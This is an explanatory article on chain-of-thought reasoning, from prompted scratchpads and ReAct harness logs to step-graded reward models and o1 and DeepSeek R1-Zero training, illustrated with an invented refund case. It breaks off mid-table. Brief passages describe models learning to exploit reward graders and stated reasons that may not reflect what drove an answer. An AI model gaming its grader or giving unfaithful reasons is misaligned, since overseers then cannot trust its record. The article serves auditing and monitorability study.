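# Native chain-of-thought reasoning and externally logged scratchpads

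## Two places where a model's working can be written down

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a task before giving its answer. This text can be part of the model's ordinary output, in which case the software around the model prompts it to write the text and keeps a copy. It can also appear in a separate channel before the answer, because the model was trained to reason there. In that case, the company that runs the model decides who can see it.

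Two companies are usually involved. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and runs it on its own servers. The developer uses the model to build a product, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service desk, and is responsible for what that product does.

### Why writing things down helps a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes in all the text so far, called its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Text the model has already produced is therefore input for the next token, just as the user's question is.

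Writing down intermediate steps helps a model calculate. Suppose a shop takes returns for 30 days, and a customer who received a coffee grinder on 3 March asks on 13 April to send it back. A model that first writes "41 days since delivery" then only has to compare 41 with 30 to answer. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares this to a schoolchild's scratch paper, because once step one is in the context, the model can use it to compute step two.

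Nearly all leading models are transformers, which need written text for long reasoning because of how they are built. A transformer is a stack of layers, and information about each token passes through it from bottom to top. A layer can draw on what lower layers worked out for earlier tokens, but nothing inside the network travels back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from late in the stack can therefore reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token back in. In a network with L layers, the longest chain of dependent steps behind a single answer token runs through L layers. If the model writes n tokens first, the longest possible chain grows to (n + 1) × L. Korbak and colleagues call this use of text working memory, and conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning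 in a transformer must pass through it at some point.

That "must" applies only to long chains. A model can do a short computation in one pass through its layers, without writing down the steps. Such unwritten reasoning can solve part or all of a task, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) notes that some architectural changes make models better at it.

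### The harness, the scratchpad and native reasoning

A model by itself turns text into more text. To look up an order or change a file, it needs a harness, which is the software that builds its prompts, runs its tools, feeds the results back and repeats these steps until the task is done. A model working inside a harness is an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which the coding product Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

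The terminology is not settled. Many people call the same software a scaffold, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines scaffolding as additional software built around an AI system to help it perform a task. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some writers use "scaffold" for what the developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the part that executes it, although the two overlap in practice. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation harness" for something different, the infrastructure that hosts an agent during a test, tracks its calls to the model and handles the grading.

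The harness log is the record that the developer's own software keeps of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step as one of the harness's ordinary duties, alongside running tools and maintaining memory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what a full log would contain: the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the user's messages, outside material such as web pages, and the model's reasoning, actions and replies. It would also contain the inputs and outputs of the smaller components around the model, such as filters, with timestamps and identifiers that show which model or component was at work. The developer can record anything that passes through the harness in readable form without anyone's permission.

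A scratchpad is a place in the ordinary output where the model writes its steps because the harness requires it. For example, the prompt might require each turn to start with a line headed "Thought". The harness copies that line into the log along with everything else, and anyone with access to the log can read it.

Native reasoning is chain of thought that a model has learned in training to produce unprompted, in a channel separate from its answer. Its full text is the raw reasoning. The largest closed providers withhold the raw reasoning and instead return a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account for the user or developer, or an encrypted reasoning block, which the developer can store but only the provider can read. A developer who runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines receives the raw reasoning as plain text.

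Training also affects the two kinds of text differently. Korbak and colleagues point out that steps from a model without reasoning training are output like any other, and training pushes all of a model's output towards looking helpful and harmless. The pressure on native reasoning is less direct because the reward goes mainly to the final answer, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. If that is right, native reasoning reveals more than the steps from a model without reasoning training, which are easier to obtain.

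### Two jobs

Written steps help the model reach an answer and leave a record for someone else. *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) describes the chain of thought as holding the model's own working notes, from which people may also "coincidentally" learn what the model is thinking.

The scratchpad informs readers only coincidentally, because the calculation does not depend on a reader. "41 days since delivery" helps the model as soon as it is in the context, and it would help just as much if the harness later deleted the line or the provider encrypted it before returning it. A replacement for the scratchpad can therefore help the model calculate as well as the original did, or better, and still fail to show people its reasons. The quality of the answers would not reveal this failure, so people would notice it only when they looked for the reasons behind a particular answer.

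*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) distinguishes three things that written reasoning may do in an agent: work out something the next action depends on, store notes for later in the task, or describe a decision that was made without it. Text that only describes a decision contributes nothing to the answer, but it looks just like a reason. Common definitions don't separate these functions. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, refers to an AI generating "intermediate steps or explanations", which covers both text that helps work out the answer and text that describes it.

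Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the available record can tell whether a model did a specified thing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, defines monitorability a little more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. Either property can be present without the other. Perfectly faithful reasoning is no use to the developer if nobody outside the provider can read it. And a list of tool calls, without any reasoning, may be enough to show that an agent opened a certain customer's file.

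### An invented example: a refund of 180 euros

In a made-up example, an online shop has a support agent that can approve refunds. A customer bought a coffee grinder for 180 euros, received it on 3 March, and writes on 13 April: "It is much louder than I expected and sometimes it stops. I would like my money back." The shop's policy allows a refund within 30 days for a change of mind and within 90 days for a fault. Forty-one days have passed, so the customer qualifies only if the complaint is about a fault. "Louder than I expected" sounds like a change of mind, but "sometimes it stops" sounds like a fault. The agent, whose only tool returns the order and the policy together, approves the refund.

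Suppose first that the harness asked for a scratchpad. The shop is the developer, and its harness log would contain these lines after the customer's message:

| Line | Text | Who wrote it | Who stores it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | "The customer mentions noise and stopping. I need the delivery date and the refund rules." | The model | The shop | The shop, and anyone it shows the log to |
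| Action | Look up order 5512 | The model (the harness then ran it) | The shop | The same |
| Observation | Grinder, 180 euros, delivered 3 March. Change of mind: 30 days. Fault: 90 days. | The shop's order system | The shop | The same |
| Thought | "41 days, too late for a change of mind. But a grinder that stops is faulty, so the 90-day rule applies. Refund in full." | The model | The shop | The same |
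| Answer | "We have approved your refund of 180 euros." | The model | The shop; the customer has a copy | The same, and the customer |

Now suppose the shop has switched to a closed provider's model with native reasoning and stopped asking for a scratchpad. The customer, the order and the outcome are the same.

| Line | Text | Who wrote it | Who stores it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
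| Unreadable block | A long string of random-looking characters | The model wrote the reasoning; the provider encrypted it | The shop stores the string | The provider only |
| Summary | "Planned to look up the order and the refund policy." | The provider's software, working from the raw reasoning | The shop | The shop, and anyone it shows the log to |
| Tool call | Look up order 5512 | The model (the harness then ran it) | The shop | The same |
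| Tool result | Grinder, 180 euros, delivered 3 March. Change of mind: 30 days. Fault: 90 days. | The shop's order system | The shop | The same |
| Second unreadable block | Another string of the same kind | The model wrote the reasoning; the provider encrypted it | The shop stores the string | The provider only |
| Second summary | "Checked the order against the refund policy and confirmed eligibility." | The provider's software, working from the raw reasoning | The shop | The shop, and anyone it shows the log to |
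| Answer | "We have approved your refund of 180 euros." | The model | The shop; the customer has a copy | The same, and the customer |

In both cases the model ran on the provider's servers, so the provider may also hold a copy of the exchange for a time.

The lookup, its result and the reply are word for word the same in both logs, and the shop can check all three against its own order system. The second log's summary is accurate, but it leaves out the sentence "a grinder that stops is faulty", which was the only place where the deciding judgement appeared.

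The shop also cannot reconstruct that sentence from what remains. The model might have classed the complaint as a fault, misread the policy and applied 90 days to every return, or treated the customer's annoyance as a reason for generosity. Each would leave the same call, result and reply. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a record of execution differs from a record of reasoning, and that saved execution states are not in general enough to reconstruct the reasoning. The scratchpad line is weaker evidence than it looks. It gives the shop a stated reason that a person can check against the policy and dispute, but that reason may not be why the model approved the refund.

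### What an auditor would ask

Auditing a system means establishing afterwards, from records, what it did, on what basis and why. (*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses "audit" only for checks on a model before its release, and "investigate" for the work that follows an incident.) Kirgis and colleagues, who write about benchmark tests, argue that an outcome shows what an agent achieved, while "only logs reveal how and why". They also sort the contents of a log by which component produced each part. In the refund example, this would help distinguish an error by the order system, such as a false delivery date, from an error by the model, such as a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct date.

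Suppose the shop's accountants query the refund two months later. Whichever of the two logs they open, they would want to know:

- What exactly did the model have in its context when it approved the refund? That includes the shop's standing instructions and the version of the policy in force on 13 April.
- Did the lookup run, and did it return the right order? Ezell and colleagues give the example of a support agent that usually consults a customer's order history, but falls back on generic advice when the order system limits its requests.
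- Did the agent treat the complaint as a fault or as a change of mind, and on the strength of which words?
- If the refund was a mistake, where did it arise? Ezell and colleagues separate failures of observation, understanding, decision and execution. In this case the agent could have overlooked the date, misunderstood the policy, grasped both and still made a poor choice, or approved the wrong sum.
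- Did the agent consider anything else, such as asking for a video of the grinder or passing the case to a human colleague, and what spoke against it?
- Did anything in the message other than the facts of the complaint affect the outcome?
- Where the log contains a stated reason, did that reason produce the answer?
- Does anyone else hold a fuller record of this exchange, and for how long will they keep it?

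## How a harness recorded and checked a model's steps

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers developed several ways to make a language model write its intermediate steps in its ordinary output. Most of these researchers wanted better answers, but the log also recorded the steps, and developers began using them to catch mistakes.

### From trained scratchpads to a single sentence

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad for tasks such as adding long numbers, which language models of the time often got wrong when they had to answer immediately. The researchers wrote out the intermediate steps of a known method as text and trained models to produce that text before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. In another test, the model had to evaluate polynomials,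 such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 50.7% of these right after training with scratchpads, compared with 31.8% after training on questions and answers alone.

This method needed a training set with the steps spelled out for each new kind of task. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided the training by putting eight questions with worked solutions into the prompt, before the question they wanted answered. The model then continued in the same style. Including a few examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the worked solutions more than doubled the success rate of OpenAI's largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model. Only models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, gained anything, while smaller ones wrote fluent steps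 that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the method improved the score. They had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, which allows the same extra computation without any content, and the score was about the same as with no steps. Asking for the steps after the answer didn't help either. So for these problems, the model needed intermediate results in its context before it answered.

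Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples as well. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", which raised the GSM8K score of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight manually written worked examples still did better, at 48.7%.

Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but added that nobody could yet fully describe the computations behind an answer. They then read 100 solutions by LaMDA, another Google model. Of 50 with the right answer, 48 had sound steps and two had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 with the wrong answer, 46% had only a minor error, such as a miscalculation or one missing step, and the other 54% misunderstood the question or were incoherent. These two kinds of failure need different fixes, and a list of wrong answers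 alone would not have distinguished them.

### The ReAct loop

A model that only writes steps has to rely on facts it learned in training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model look things up between steps. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting", and many later agents followed its design.

Yao and colleagues define ReAct as a small change to a standard agent. At time t, the agent has a context c_t, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a set A, such as the searches it can run. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. When the agent picks a piece of text from L, that text is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the outside world or bring back information. It only lengthens the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought). In the code for one of the experiments, a text game set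 in a household, the harness answers every thought with "OK." and asks for the next move.

To answer factual questions, the agent could take three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on that page containing a given word, and "finish" submitted an answer. The prompt contained a few examples, each with thoughts, actions and observations that the researchers had written by hand. The loop below simplifies the code in Yao's *ReAct Prompting* (2023).

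```
 1  record = instructions + worked examples + question
 2  for i = 1 to 7:
 3      text = model(record + "Thought i:"), stopping before "Observation i:"
 4      thought, action = text, split at "Action i:"
 5      if the split fails:
 6          thought = first line of text
 7          action = model(record + thought + "Action i:")
 8      observation = result of running the action
 9      record = record + thought + action + observation
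10      if the action was "finish": leave the loop
11  return record
```

Line 1 writes the question into the log. Line 9 writes everything else, adding the thought, action and observation together at the end of each turn. In the refund example, the first turn would add the thought about needing the delivery date, the order lookup as the action, and the order with its policy as the observation. The second would add the thought beginning "41 days" and the answer.

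The stopping rule in line 3 prevents the model from writing the observations itself. Every worked example in the prompt has an observation after each action, so without the rule the model would tend to write one too. The harness stops the model after each action and inserts the tool's actual output.

The log is complete because "record" is both the log and the next prompt. The model keeps no notes between calls and has only the text the harness sends, so a thought in turn 2 can influence an action in turn 5 only through the record, either directly or through an entry in between. A developer is unlikely to forget to save the thoughts, because the model needs them to keep track of the task.

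This guarantee covers only the text that passed from turn to turn. When the split in line 4 fails, the harness keeps the first line and drops the rest. The code prints the full text on the screen and counts the failure, but the returned record does not contain the dropped part. The harness also retries a Wikipedia request that times out, up to ten times, without recording the retries. Yao's code includes a second logging component, attached to the Wikipedia tool, which saves only actions and observations, so an auditor who received that file would find every search and result but none of the thoughts.

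### What ReAct achieved

Yao and colleagues ran the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on four tasks, comparing ReAct prompts with versions that left out the actions or the thoughts.

| Task | What counts as success | Thoughts only | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages | Exact match with the reference answer | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
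| FEVER: factual claims to support or refute | Correct verdict | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld: household chores in a text game | Chore completed, best of six prompts | Not tested | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop: shopping on a simulated website | Product meets every requirement | Not tested | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The gains were large in the two tasks that take many moves. Without thoughts, the agent lost track of what it had already done or failed to break the chore into parts. The 71% came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than plain chain of thought. The best result there, 35.1%, came from combining the two. The harness ran ReAct first and, if there was no answer after seven turns, had the model write 21 separate chains of thought and took the most common answer.

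The researchers then read 200 HotpotQA logs, half from ReAct and half from plain chain of thought, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. An invented fact or step caused 56% of the plain chain-of-thought failures. The researchers found no such case among ReAct's failures, 47% of which came from poor reasoning and 23% from searches that returned nothing useful. Even among correct solutions, 14% of those from chain of thought and 6% of those from ReAct rested on something invented, which scoring only the answers would have missed.

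Because the thoughts were plain text in the harness, a person could edit one mid-run to change what the agent did next. Yao and colleagues took the thoughts to show the basis of the model's decisions, although *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's performance gains to worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions.

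### Simple checks on a logged step

Once each step was a separate entry in a log, developers could make the harness check it before continuing. Checking the format takes the least work. The Wikipedia tool in Yao's code accepts an action only if it has the form of a search, a lookup or a finish, though a correctly formatted search for the wrong person still passes. For anything else, it returns "Invalid action" and repeats the offending text. That message is recorded as the observation, so the model can correct itself in the next turn and a later reader can see what went wrong.

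Arithmetic is also easy to check. If a model writes "23 − 20 = 3", a short program can find the equation and recompute it. The harness in the refund example could check "41 days since delivery" the same way, because the order gives the delivery date and the message is dated. Wei and colleagues found small mistakes, including miscalculations, in nearly half of the wrong solutions they examined, so this check catches a common kind of error.

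Nye and colleagues took recomputation much further. They trained a model to predict a Python program's execution by writing each line in the order it would run, along with the value of every variable at that point. Software can then run the program and compare the true sequence with the model's, entry by entry. Their best model predicted the final output correctly on 26.6% of the test tasks and got the whole sequence right on 24.6%. On the tasks that account for the difference, the model gave the right output after a wrong step.

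Few steps have an exact counterpart of this kind, but many contain a name, date or figure that the model took from a document. In a ReAct log, the document appears as an observation just above the thought that uses it, so the harness can search the observation for the item. In the refund example, "the 90-day rule" matches the policy text "Fault: 90 days". But no document contains the sentence "a grinder that stops is faulty", which is a judgement about how the policy applies to this customer. A text search cannot confirm or refute it. *PRO-Step* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems that retrieve passages while they reason. It trains a grader to judge both whether the passages support a step and whether the step is logical, since a step can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

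### Limiting what a step can contain

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) split every step into two calls and gave each call only part of the information, to prevent certain errors instead of looking for them afterwards.

Suppose the context C_t is a list of statements and q is the question. One step then works as follows:

1. Selection: the model receives C_t and q, and picks out a few statements, s_t.
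2. Inference: the model receives s_t alone and derives one new statement, f_t.
3. The harness adds the new statement to the list, so that C_{t+1} = C_t ∪ {f_t}.

The harness repeats this a fixed number of times and takes the last new statement as the answer.

In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The list includes the statements that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white, along with others about swans and frogs. In the first step, the model selects the two statements about Brian and infers that lions are often white. In the second, it selects this rule and "Greg is a lion", and infers that Greg is white. A reader of the log can see that the rule is based on a single lion and decide how far to trust it.

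When the researchers let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts. So they had it score how likely each listed statement was as the next piece of text, and the harness selected the highest-scoring one. The model could not invent a fact during selection because it did not write the selection. In a later version with additional training, the model output only sentence numbers and the software looked up the sentences. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up by Creswell and Shanahan, also restricted selections to existing statements.

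The inference call never receives the question, so the model cannot jump to a likely answer and fill in a justification. It has to work with whatever the selection contains. Creswell and colleagues therefore call their traces causal, meaning that each step depends on the one before it by design. In ReAct and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model sees the question throughout and could in principle ignore its own steps.

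The split also improved the answers. On ten sets of logic problems, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 2.94% when it answered directly, 41.32% with a chain of thought and 58.75% with selection and inference. A model forty times as large reached 44.03% with a chain of thought. However, the problems supplied every necessary fact in advance. The method also had no way to detect when it had done enough steps, and it added false inferences to the list along with true ones, so later steps could build on them. Creswell and colleagues suggested adding verifiers to catch false inferences.

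### Grading every step

People can judge steps that simple programs cannot check, so researchers collected these judgements and trained models to imitate them. Researchers call this process supervision, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final answer. A model trained to judge steps is called a process reward model.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. This meant a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They labelled that step and all later ones incorrect, and all earlier steps correct. This gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

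They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer still contained a wrong step. They called the second figure the trace error, and cared about it because software can easily filter out wrong answers but can't easily detect bad reasoning behind a right one.

The two kinds of supervision led to similar error rates on final answers. When a reward model chose among candidate solutions, the error rate was 16.6% for models supervised only on final answers and 14.8% for models that had learned from worked solutions. The reasoning differed far more. For models rewarded directly for final answers, the trace error, which is the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained a wrong step, was at least 12.4%. The best process-based method reduced it to 3.8%.

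A reward model trained only on final-answer labels gave step grades that agreed better with human step labels than with the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warned that this effect might be specific to GSM8K. The lowest trace error, 3.4%, came from a system using this type of reward model. The annotators sometimes disagreed, so that figure falls to zero if an error counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 6.8% if one rater is enough.

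Lightman and colleagues ran a larger test in 2023, which *PRO-Step* credits as the first to demonstrate that checking each step in this way improves mathematical reasoning. They used MATH, a much harder collection of problems, and gathered about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They chose which solutions to label by active learning, which favours the examples likely to teach the grader most. The process reward model then chose among many attempts at each problem, and the system solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. Process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision, including on final answers. The difference from the earlier study may be due to the harder problems, to having about eighty times as many labels, or to both.

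To choose between whole solutions, the grader has to combine its step grades into one score. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual rule. Let E_t = 1 if step t contains an error and E_t = 0 if it does not. After reading the question Q and the steps up to t, the grader estimates

r_t = P(E_t = 0 | Q, s_1, …, s_t),

the probability that step t is free of error. The score of a solution with K steps is the product r_1 × r_2 × … × r_K. If each estimate is accurate on the assumption that the earlier steps were correct, the product is the probability that the solution contains no error at all.

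Here are three made-up solutions of ten steps each:

| Step grades | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.98 | 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Nine at 0.98, and step 7 at 0.30 | 0.98⁹ × 0.30 ≈ 0.25 | 0.91 |
| All ten at 0.87 | 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25 | 0.87 |

One doubtful step lowers the product from 0.82 to 0.25, while the average barely moves. The product suits mathematics, where a single false step can ruin everything after it. The second and third solutions have the same score for different reasons, so an auditor needs the separate grades. In the second solution, those grades identify step 7 as the place to start reading. Multiplying the grades also penalises long solutions. Fifty steps at 0.98 score only 0.36, even though no single step looks suspicious.

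Developers have since extended step grading beyond school mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026), for instance, grades the steps of biology laboratory protocols and names the type of error. Some newer graders write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so a person can see why a step was rejected. Many developers now generate the labels automatically to save human labour.

The grades are still predictions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts them with programmatic checks, which compute a verdict by a fixed rule. It also notes that whether an agent's individual action was correct is often unclear, so developers estimate it from how the task ended. In the refund example, looking up the order was sensible, but it was not correct in the way that 3 + 6 = 9 is correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process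 reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, where prompting a general model to criticise each step worked better. If developers train a model to get high grades, it can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on such grades as the main reward.

### The price of a checkable log

All of these checks depend on software finding the steps in the text, and it often failed to. In a table of results, these harness errors look like the model's mistakes. In one of Nye and colleagues' experiments, the model traced programs reasonably well but gave the last variable the wrong name. The scoring program looked for the name "output" and put the accuracy at roughly zero. After the researchers changed it to look for the name the model had used, the accuracy was 26.5%. Kojima and colleagues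 took the first number in the model's final reply, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

Fixed formats had drawbacks even when the parsing worked. Yao and colleagues attributed ReAct's higher rate of reasoning errors on HotpotQA to its strict order of thought, action and observation. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for free-form chains of thought. In one frequent error, the model repeated the same thought and action until it ran out of turns.

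These methods also needed additional model calls. Kojima and colleagues used two per question, one to get the steps and one to extract the answer from them. ReAct needed one for every turn and sent the whole record each time. If the initial prompt takes 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 200, the model reads 7 × 2,000 + 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 6) = 18,200 tokens over seven calls, compared with 2,000 for a single direct answer. Selection-inference scores every statement on the list before drawing each conclusion. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions per problem so that a grader could pick the best. Labeling steps also took human time, and they discarded about a fifth of their step labels, mostly because the annotator disagreed too often with others.

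These checks covered only what the model had written. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the scratchpad as giving outside verifiers more to check without constraining or validating the moves from one state to the next. In the refund example, the harness could confirm the format of the thought, recompute the 41 days and find the 90-day rule in the policy, and a grader might give the sentence about the faulty grinder 0.95. If the customer's irritated tone had also pushed the model towards approval, and the model had written nothing about it, all of these checks would still have passed.

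## How reasoning was trained into the model and displaced prompted steps

Kojima and colleagues got a model to write out its steps by adding a sentence to its answer, and Yao and colleagues did so by putting handwritten examples in the prompt. A model can also be trained to work through problems without such prompting. Nye and colleagues had done this for a few tasks in 2021, but only with training sets that spelled out every step. The methods behind today's reasoning models mostly need problems and a way to check the final answer.

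### Training on the model's own solutions

*STaR* (2022), by Zelikman and colleagues, has the model write its own training examples. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The method starts from a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers, and repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. Software compares each answer with the known one and keeps only the chains of thought that led to a correct answer.
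3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers train the model on the solutions from steps 2 and 3.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) defines the filter formally. For a question x with known answer y, the model π generates reasoning r̂ and an answer ŷ. The pair is added to the training set only if ŷ = y, and training then increases log π(y, r̂ | x), the log probability that the model produces this reasoning and this answer. The filter checks only the answer, so the method never evaluates r̂ directly.

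According to the review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), STaR's gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger (training it further on examples of a task). The model needed some initial ability for STaR to work, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had too little even for arithmetic.

The filter is weak when guessing often succeeds. *STaR* reports that yes-or-no decisions, for example, yield many poor rationales, and leaves open how to remove them. The coffee grinder refund is such a decision. A model that approved or refused refunds at random would be right about half the time, and the reasons it gave in those cases would all enter the training set.

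Another problem is that in step 3 the model writes its reasoning with the answer already in its context, and training then teaches it to produce the same text before an answer. Some of its training data is therefore justification written after the fact. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that STaR's focus on accuracy often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to how often it is right.

V-STaR, a later version of STaR, trained a separate verifier on the wrong solutions that STaR discards. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that V-STaR improved results on common code and mathematics tests by 4% to 17%. Quiet-STaR, another later version, trained a model to generate short rationales alongside each token it predicts in any text, which extended the method beyond questions with an answer key.

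### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released the first widely used model with native reasoning, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison suggested thinking of the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick.

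On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model without native reasoning, solved 12%. In simulated programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o the 11th. o1's accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the trained model spent reasoning about a question. The gains were largest where an answer is clearly right or wrong. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them strongly preferred the early version of o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

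CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked, and that observers thought it included human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, so outsiders could not study the training or the reasoning text. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method and the models it had trained that way.

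### The reward in DeepSeek's R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two main models, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network trained to continue text from web pages and e-books. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1 went through several further training stages, mainly to make its output more readable and the model more useful for general work.

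A short template told R1-Zero to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. DeepSeek set no other requirements for the reasoning, because it suspected that human patterns of thought would limit what the model could discover. The reward had two parts of equal weight:

- The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. In mathematics, the model had to put its result in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. In programming, software ran the code against prepared tests.
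- The format reward depended on whether the reasoning stood between the right markers.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without reward models because it had found that a model learns to exploit them during long training. It also left out process reward models, which grade each step, so R1-Zero's steps went ungraded, even though Uesato and colleagues had reduced reasoning errors by supervising the steps.

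DeepSeek hoped the format reward would make the reasoning easier to interpret and analyse. But the reward, as published, depends only on whether the reasoning is between the right markers, so nonsense would earn the same format reward as a clear derivation.

A reward is only useful in comparison. If a model scores 1 on a question, that may be an achievement or a matter of course. The algorithm that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore has the model answer each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

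A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, but four are enough to show the calculation. Suppose their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The correct attempts get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then makes the first and fourth attempts more likely and the second and third less likely.

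If only one attempt had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. The format reward also has no effect when every attempt earns it, because adding the same number to every reward changes neither the distances from the mean nor the standard deviation.

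### Every token gets the same credit

An attempt can run to thousands of tokens, but it has only one advantage. GRPO adjusts the model to increase

(1/G) × Σ_i [ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL ].

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. If A_i is positive, the sum grows when the attempt becomes more likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ_i beyond a set range in a single update. The last term, D_KL, penalizes moving away from an earlier reference copy of the model, with weight β.

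The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens:

log π(o_i | q) = Σ_t log π(token t | q, earlier tokens).

Ignoring the clipping and the penalty, the adjustment multiplies this entire sum by A_i, so a decisive step, a digression and a false start in the same attempt all get the same factor.

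Here is what that would mean if someone trained a model on the refund case, with "approve" as the known answer. The four attempts are invented:

| Attempt | Reasoning | Decision | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "41 days, too late for a change of mind. But a grinder that stops is faulty, so the 90-day rule applies." | Approve | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | "41 days. The complaint is about noise, so this is a change of mind." | Refuse | 0 | −1 |
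| 3 | "A grinder that stops is faulty, so the 90-day rule applies. But 101 days have passed." | Refuse | 0 | −1 |
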